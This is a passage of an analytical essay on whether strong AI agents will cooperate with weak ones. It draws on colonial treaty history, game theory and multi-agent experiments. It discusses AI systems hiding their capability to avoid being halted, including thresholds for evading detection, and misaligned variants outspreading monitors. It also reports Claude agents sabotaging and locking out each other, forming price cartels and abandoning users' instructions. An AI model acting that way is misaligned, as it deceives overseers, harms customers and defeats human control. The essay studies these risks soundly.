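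Counting treaties as peaceful trades is also misleading. According to the Independent Institute, payments for Native land had reached about $800 million by the twentieth century, but a payment doesn't show that the seller was free to refuse. In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) object that earlier models allow only free exchange or all-out war. In their model, settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and driving away game animals. The Native group then decides how much to resist, the settlers make an offer for the land, and war follows only if the group rejects it.

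The settlers in this model use violence to lower the price. They use more of it when resistance is harder for the Native group, and less when activists make resistance easier. They are also more likely to make an acceptable offer when the group depends on the settlers' economy, so peace can be a sign of dependence. The United States strengthened its position by keeping rival buyers out, which left Native nations without the outside offers that protect a weaker party.

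The treaties also got worse for the tribes. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, describes a computer analysis that scored the wording of about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 by harshness. The terms turned harsher in the 1820s, as the power of the United States grew relative to that of the tribes. An 1871 reform that gave the House of Representatives more say over such agreements made little difference. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

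This evidence better supports the theory's claim about rising nations than its claim about declining ones. It shows a rising side demanding more as it grew stronger, and Spirling notes that that side didn't always keep its promises. The evidence doesn't show that declining nations generally attacked early to avoid a worse peace.

### Where neither side could compel the other

*The Middle Ground* (White, 1991) describes how French officials and traders and the mostly Algonquian-speaking Native villagers around the Great Lakes built a lasting accommodation, with shared practices for trade, diplomacy and settling disputes. They often misunderstood each other, but they turned even their misunderstandings into customs that both could accept.

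White argues that this accommodation depended on a rough balance of power and on each side needing something the other had. Neither had enough force to make the other obey. The French had the most influence when they gave goods freely and settled quarrels among their allies. When they used force instead, their special status began to fade. The accommodation ended when Native people lost the power to make it necessary, and the American republic could then dictate terms.

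France was far more powerful than any of these villages, but much of its strength was unavailable in the Great Lakes region. By analogy, a strong AI agent's overall capability may matter less than how much of that capability it can use against a particular partner.

Historians dispute White's account. Gilles Havard sees the French as masters of the region and treats mediation as a tool for manipulating Native people. White replies in the preface to the 2011 edition that mediation was largely a Native practice, and that French officials found it expensive and frustrating. James Merrell found that mediators on the Pennsylvania frontier failed to create a comparable common world. White accepts that this could be true of Pennsylvania without being true of the Great Lakes.

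Others object to using the middle ground as a general law. In *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, Deloria (2006) warns that readers have reduced it to a metaphor for compromise. Because the idea depends on roughly equal power, Deloria thinks the number of other places it fits may be "severely" limited. In *Morally Obfuscating the Middle Ground*, Craddick (2017) argues that some historians have overstated Native agency to create a sense of parity where there was little.

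The timing does match in the two cases. The *Encyclopedia of the Great Plains* describes treaties as a practical alternative while neither colonial power could defeat Native nations, and as a means of acquiring their land once the population balance shifted after 1812. But disease, migration and competition between empires also shaped these relations, so neither case can show how much of the change was due to the speed of the power shift.

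### Halting the transition

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to the period when AI stops depending on humans. In this part of the model, humans and an AI reach an agreement, and humans can then halt the development of more capable and independent AI. If they do, the agreement stays in force. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position.

Suppose the first agreement is worth 40 to humans and 60 to the AI. Further development would raise the total to 300, but humans would get only 30 of it. Humans should therefore halt development, even though both sides would be better off with a split of 50 and 250. If the AI could bind itself to that split in advance, humans would have no reason to stop. Mohseni notes that the problem would also be solved if the AI cared enough about humans, but the AI would then be helping them at least partly for their own sake.

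It is hard to make a promise that binds an AI, because the AI may later outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides must also bargain over the promise's terms, which will reflect the power each has at the time. Mohseni therefore advises building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition.

Humans also have to know when to halt, but if they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its ability, whether or not it cares about humans. In Mohseni's model, if highly capable AIs aren't too common, they all hide their ability when the loss from hiding is less than (1 − η)*V*, where *V* is the value of continuing and η is the chance that a test detects the concealment. If an AI loses 1 by hiding and continuing is worth 10, tests deter concealment only if they detect it more than 90% of the time. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the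 decision to halt on capability alone.

Weak AI agents usually can't halt the development of stronger ones. A small AI system can stop helping a large one, but it can't stop the large system's developer from training a successor. The small system has something like the power humans have in the theoretical model only if that training depends on its data or work.

### What happens when a new model takes over

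When an owner replaces the model behind an agent, the successor may not remember what its predecessor owed, or may see no reason to repay it. New models arrive often; OpenAI alone released at least three between March and July 2026.

The effect on reciprocity is an inference, but its size is easy to estimate. Suppose an agent gets a new model every two months on average. If agents trade weekly, the chance of a replacement before the next round is about one in nine. A δ of 0.9 then falls to 0.80 if successors never honour old favours, and to 0.85 if half of them do. If agents trade hourly, the chance is about one in 1,500, and δ barely changes.

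An announced retirement date could harm reciprocity more than an unexpected replacement, because both agents know which round is the last. The owner can limit the damage by saving the retiring agent's records and telling the new model to honour them. The owner then becomes the lasting partner, and reciprocity depends on whether the owner expects to need the other side again.

Replacement also affects which kinds of agent survive. In Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves humans 20% of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of their resources, the expected loss is 15%, which is less than the aligned variant gives up, so misaligned variants spread. If the monitors take 60%, the expected loss is 30% and misaligned variants die out, at least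 while they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In this example, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

Similar selection could weaken reciprocity. If owners keep whichever model earns the most, a model that returns old favours may be replaced by one that doesn't, unless partners punish the owner for the change.

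### When the leader may be overtaken

Frequent releases also change which developer is ahead. Anthropic appears to have overtaken OpenAI recently, and could fall behind again. A developer that expects to fall behind someday has a reason to treat weaker partners well now. Barnett made a similar argument about AI systems.

A simple model, which is again an illustration, shows how strong this reason could be. Each year, the leading developer can help the follower at a cost of 1, and its help is worth 5. The follower has nothing useful to give back. If the ranks are permanent, any help is charity. Now suppose the two developers swap places with probability *s* each year, and each helps when it leads as long as the other has always done so. If helping costs *c* and is worth *b*, the leader gains by helping when

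*s* ≥ *c*(1 − δ) / [δ(*b* − *c*)].

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a 2.8% chance of changing places each year is enough to sustain reciprocity. If δ is 0.5, the chance must be at least 25%. The follower's promise to repay is credible because, after taking the lead, it too may be overtaken.

The result depends on ranks continuing to change. If one developer expects to take the lead permanently, it has no reason to repay earlier help, so its partner has no reason to give that help. A lead could become permanent if the leader's AI speeds up its own research so much that nobody can catch up. A leader would also have little reason to help a follower that will never lead. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna won't overtake GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small company that runs an old open-weight model is unlikely to overtake anyone.

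Replacing models weakens ties between particular agents, especially those that seldom trade. When the lead changes hands between developers, rivals can have a reason to make all their models behave well, but only if each developer's reputation carries over from one model to the next. A user who rents a strong model for one job, however, is unlikely to care whether its developer will be behind next year.

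### Paying or binding in advance

In Powell's example, the declining side fights because waiting is worth at most 4.96 and fighting is worth 5.6. The calculation assumes that the rising side can hand over no more than the current round's output. If the rising side had savings, it could pay the missing 0.64 immediately. It would still do better than by fighting, since peace is worth 5.04 to it before the payment and fighting is worth 2.4.

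The owner of a rising AI agent could make such a payment in money, but the payment has to hold its value. If prices keep falling thirteenfold a year, a voucher for a fixed amount of work by today's model would lose about 92% of its value in a year. Payment in advance also lets the weaker agent take the money and leave, so the stronger one may prefer to pay in instalments. But smaller instalments do less to make up for future losses.

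A deposit leaves the risk with the stronger side. Suppose S promises 0.3 of its full help in every round and forfeits a deposit if it stops. With δ at 0.9, breaking the promise saves S at most 3 in total, so a deposit larger than 3 is enough even if W's help becomes worthless. But if S could later earn four times as much with the same computing power, the deposit would have to exceed 12. The deposit also fails if S can recover it by deceiving or attacking whoever holds it. Once W's help has lost its value, S keeps helping only to avoid losing the deposit, so the arrangement is no longer reciprocal.

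Two agents can agree on future terms before either knows how far apart their capabilities will be. Suppose their joint output is 100 and the weaker agent is to receive 10, either as a fixed payment or as a 10% share. If output grows to 1,000, the fixed payment is only 1% of the total, so the stronger agent gives up little by honouring the agreement. The 10% share would be 100, which is better for the weaker agent but gives the stronger one ten times as much reason to break the agreement. In either case, somebody must still be able to enforce it.

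Fearon mentions a remedy that stops the gap from growing. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack. A developer could similarly let its partner use each new model. Access through an account is a weak guarantee, because the developer can close the account once it no longer needs the partner. The developer can't take back published weights, but publishing them gives every other rival the same gain.

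## Contracts, mediators and inspection as substitutes for equal power

A weak agent that can't punish a strong one may still get a fair exchange if a third party enforces an agreement between them, or if each can check beforehand what the other will do. In theory, both methods work even if the agents meet only once. But the strong agent has to accept the arrangement, and somebody has to notice if that agent breaks the terms.

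### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts sustain cooperation between language models. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points. They played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in every possible combination of players, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

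Under repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player got new partners every round and saw those partners' recent records. A fuller version also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners.

A mediator moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all the agents know. In a donation game, for example, helping might lower the helper's payoff by 1 and raise the partner's by 3. The mediator could help for both agents if both delegate, and refuse for an agent that delegates alone. Two agents that delegate then gain 2 each. An agent that stays out to refuse gets nothing, because the mediator also refuses.

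A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose an agent that refuses while its partner helps must pay that partner 2. Refusing a helper now earns 1 instead of 3, less than the 2 from mutual help. Helping a refuser earns 1 instead of losing 1. Helping is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does, as it would be with any payment above 1. In CoopEval, the models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them, and played under the winning proposal.

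In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 if others pay it or cooperate while it defects. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | GPT-4o | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
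| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.26 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between rational players, so the differences come from how the models behaved. Reputation did badly largely because the models rewarded good records so little. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, though they defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other player 58% of the time and never gave reciprocity as a reason. When partners keep changing, a few defectors can also reduce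 cooperation across the whole group, since players have to judge old disputes they weren't part of. Extra history made the results worse, perhaps because the models handled long records poorly.

A lasting identity makes reputation possible, but it may help a weak AI agent less than theory predicts. Repetition nearly doubled the average payoff under reputation without outside enforcement.

### What the mechanisms leave to the stronger side

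The mechanisms that helped the group most also widened the gap between its members' scores. Gemini with reasoning outscored GPT-4o by 0.13 under repetition, but by more than 0.6 under mediators and contracts. GPT-4o scored about the same under repetition and contracts, and half as much under mediators. It often failed to delegate to the mediator even after working out that delegating was best, sometimes to "stay unpredictable". A short program that delegates whenever the mediator's plan is sound would fix this mistake. Capability wasn't the only factor, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged just 0.56 under contracts, partly because it was too generous to models that defected.

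CoopEval did not deliberately give players unequal power. The models differed in skill, but no player could damage another, hide what it had done or withdraw from a contract it had signed. The software carried out every payment. One of the four games, a trust game, gave the two players different roles, but neither role had a lasting advantage.

Consent is a harder problem for unequal partners. All four mechanisms leave the players free to act as they would have otherwise, so the mechanisms can secure only agreements that both sides prefer to having no agreement. In the earlier example of one-sided punishment, the strong player S gained 3 per round by coercing the weak player W and only 2 from mutual help, so S would turn down a contract for mutual help. W needs an enforcer that can act without S's permission, or one that can first take away S's ability to threaten.

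### Agents that read each other's programs

Agents can also cooperate without an enforcer if each can read the program that will make the other's decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a short program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose two agents submit this program for a single round of the donation game. The texts match, so both help and gain 2. If one agent submits anything else, the texts differ and the other agent's program refuses to help, so the deviating agent gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing its program, so mutual help is an equilibrium even though they will never meet again.

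Tennenholtz proves more generally that, in games with any number of players, programs that read each other's code can sustain any outcome the players could produce that gives each at least its threat point, the most it can secure when all the others try to hold it down. Reading each other's code makes these agreements credible, but they can still be very unequal and unfair. If S can punish W as harshly as in the earlier example, W's threat point is so low that S can use its program to demand W's help for nothing in return and to punish W for submitting any program that doesn't provide it.

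The test for identical text is also brittle. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that it fails against any program that behaves the same way but is worded differently, even if only one variable has been renamed. Glass replaces the programs with plain-language descriptions of strategies, which a language model interprets. In each round, the model compares the two players' descriptions, and then one player, the dictator, either keeps 60 units or shares them equally. Among nine strategies, the one that shared with exactly those that would share with it scored highest, and the one that always took everything scored lowest.

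This favours the weaker side only because the roles alternate. Glass's payoffs rise more slowly as a player gets richer, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Two players that each share only if the other does will both do better than two that always take, provided that each is the recipient in at least about one round in six. A strong agent that is always the dictator has no reason to share, however clear it is from the weak agent's description that it would share in return.

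### When only the stronger agent can look inside

Often only the stronger of two agents can run a copy of the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to find out what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and she loses her savings. She expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

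Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to simulate the AI at a cost of $7,000. The original outcome without trust is still possible, but so is a better equilibrium. In it, the AI cooperates 93% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Her average gain is $16,250 and Bobble's is $25,000. Some defection remains because Alice would stop paying for simulations if the AI always cooperated.

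Their payoffs also show who benefits when inspection gets cheaper. If a simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, the AI, Bobble, defects with probability *c*/100 and Alice gains 25 − 1.25*c*, so the equilibrium disappears once *c* exceeds 20. Below that, Bobble gets 25 regardless of *c*, and Alice gets the full benefit of cheaper simulation. A weak agent gets hired if it is cheap enough to inspect, but it gains nothing more if inspection becomes cheaper still.

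Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, when it takes little effort, can make both players better off whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. Simulation can also help the simulated player and hurt the simulator. If a weak agent fixes a demanding strategy before the strong agent simulates it, the strong agent's best response may be to accept the demand. The rigid machine exploited an unlimited player in the same way.

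**When being readable hurts.** In a game of pure conflict, such as Matching Pennies, simulation can only help the simulator.

Simulation can even hurt both players. In another example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them would protect the money with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate that partner's choice of password, it can steal the money. The partner who would set the password foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both earn nothing. Similarly, a weak agent whose leverage is its control of a database gains if a partner can verify that it will deliver the data, but loses if the same inspection reveals how to get into the database.

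One-sided simulation also builds trust in only one direction. If W must deliver its work before S pays, W can't check whether S will pay. S could solve this by putting its promise in a short program that W can read and a third party will run. But weaker models are worse at checking even short programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could tell if each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 75%. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, the scores fell to 84% and 66%, so obscure code increased the weaker model's disadvantage.

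Inspection also fails if S shows W one program and runs another. Kovařík and colleagues add that simulation works only if the simulated agent cannot tell it from a real interaction, which becomes harder to ensure as agents grow more capable.

### When more information destroys trades

A less intrusive form of inspection is to tell agents each other's costs and values. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, until the bid was below the asking price.

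With coarse information, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while with full information they knew every exact value and cost. The table gives the share of possible gains that groups of identical models achieved.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
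| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The right buyers and sellers still met, but they failed to agree on prices for some trades that would have benefited both. When the agents had exact figures, sellers running on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers running on all but one model bid further below their values. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, full information lowered the gains in all six combinations, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

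The effect of exact values depends on the task and the model. In two-way trades involving two goods, they lowered the joint gains of GPT-6 Sol from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised those of the smaller GPT-6 Luna from 69% to 79%. With ten goods, where good trades are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models. Weaker agents may need more detail to find a good deal, while stronger agents may already find one and use the detail to press for a larger share. No experiment paired Sol with Luna, so this is an inference.

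When Erdogan and colleagues gave a mediator the exact values and told it to maximise total gains, subject to both sides' acceptance, the outcomes were nearly optimal. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with exact values. A weak agent has good reason to reveal its true limit to a trusted mediator but not to its partner.

### Claude agents without an enforcer

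Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on what agents do when nobody enforces any rules. In one of its experiments, three to eight Claude agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's prices on a public listings board. The agents cooperated stably at their customers' expense, and any mechanism that makes agreements easier to keep could also strengthen a cartel.

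In other experiments, agents failed to coordinate because they were too alike. Agents that shared a computing queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

The experiment closest to a struggle for power gave three copies of one model incompatible instructions for rewriting the same piece of software. None knew about the others at first, but they soon took each other for saboteurs and began to sabotage each other's work. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or went unresolved. But the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace,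 and Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make agents more cooperative.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest between their versions of the software. One agent favoured measures that looked neutral but were likely to make its own version win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Agents can thus create their own institution, but whoever writes the rules may decide the outcome. A weak agent is especially exposed if it can't tell which rules favour its partner.

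All the agents in each of these conflicts ran on the same model, so the experiments don't show how a strong model treats a weak one. They do suggest caution about using copies of one model to monitor each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies, in which case a monitor could fail in the same situations as the agents it watches.

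### Sanctions under competition

Even a sound agreement may not last if agents that break it do better than agents that keep it. The example of competing AI variants in the last section came from a general result by Mohseni. If restrained variants leave a share *x* of their resources to humans, and monitors detect a violator (a variant that leaves nothing) with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources, restraint can last only if

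σ*q* ≥ *x*.

The recipients in Mohseni's model are humans, but the condition would apply equally to strong agents that give up a share of their resources to help weaker ones, as long as owners keep whichever variant retains the most resources. A developer that retires a model, or customers who leave it, can have the same effect as a court sanction.

If *x* is 20% and monitors remove 60% of a violator's resources, they must detect at least one violator in three. Suppose they detect half of them today, but violators get better at hiding and the detection rate falls by a tenth of its current value every month. It drops below one third after four months. If monitors removed everything a violator had, restraint could last nine months, until detection fell below 20%. A harsher penalty delays the failure, but monitors can't take more than 100%, so eventually only better detection helps.

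Mohseni also shows that a few well-behaved variants can't make up for the rest. If several AIs care about the same humans, each benefits from what the others give, so each has a reason to give less. Every AI with substantial resources therefore has to meet the standard. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that violators can't spread among the monitors.

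### Platforms, developers and states

A company can enforce its own rules on the agents it owns. Enforcement is harder between companies, whose agents may be "operating without coordinated oversight mechanisms" (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025).

A marketplace or code-hosting platform is the most obvious enforcer, because it sees each transaction and can hold deposits or close accounts. But it has a reason to favour its best customers. Suppose it takes a 5% fee, and a strong agent brings it $1,000 of trade a month while each weak agent brings $10. Banning the strong agent would cost the platform $50 a month, and losing one cheated weak agent would cost it 50 cents. Unless the platform also cares about its reputation with future users, it gains by siding with the weak agents only if more than 100 of them would otherwise leave. Merchants had the same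 problem with rulers, and guilds addressed it by letting them leave together.

Developers have more direct control because they can retrain or withdraw a closed model that cheats its partners. But a developer earns money from its model and may not want to punish it for driving hard bargains with a rival's agents. Developers can't recall open-weight models.

A state depends less on any one agent's business, and it can fine an owner without that owner's consent, which matters when a weak agent's partner prefers coercion to a contract. However, states are slow. If a strong agent delivers $2.50 less than it promised in every hourly trade, it gains $21,900 in a year. If there is a one-in-five chance that a court ever rules against it, the fine would have to exceed $109,500 to deter it. The state also needs evidence and an owner within its reach.

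None of these enforcers has to be as capable as the strongest agent if checking that an agreement was kept is easier than carrying it out. A simple program can confirm that a payment arrived, that a file exists or that new code passes an agreed set of tests. A platform that holds a deposit can then release it automatically. This protects a weak agent only as far as its partner's promises can be checked this way. Nobody can reduce a careful code review to a short test, and a strong agent that is good at satisfying tests may deliver poor work that passes them.

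The other danger is that the strong agent will deceive, bribe or attack the enforcer. An enforcer that uses AI monitors can improve them as new models come out, but it will fall behind if the best models remain unreleased. Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage, laws can protect them only if another AI enforces the laws or the AI's own design makes it comply. Either way, their safety depends on the enforcer's values. A weak agent is in the same position, since it now depends on whoever controls its partner rather than on the partner itself.

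### Whether enforced help is reciprocal

Reciprocity is possible under outside enforcement. If a contract pays S only when W delivers and pays W only when S does, each side helps because the other does, and S would stop helping if W stopped delivering. The enforcer makes each side's promise believable. The conditional mediator does much the same, but the agents need no history together, so this isn't direct reciprocity in the usual sense.

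If a platform requires S to answer every request from a weaker agent or lose its account, S helps out of obedience to the platform rather than reciprocity. S would keep helping even if W gave nothing back, and would stop if the rule lapsed. Such a rule may still be worth having, and it may be the only protection available to an agent with nothing left to trade.

Many arrangements will start as the first kind and turn into the second. Long after S has stopped needing W's work, it may keep its side of a contract only because of what it would lose by breaking it, as with the deposit in the last section. To tell the two kinds apart, one would have to ask whether S would sign the contract again.
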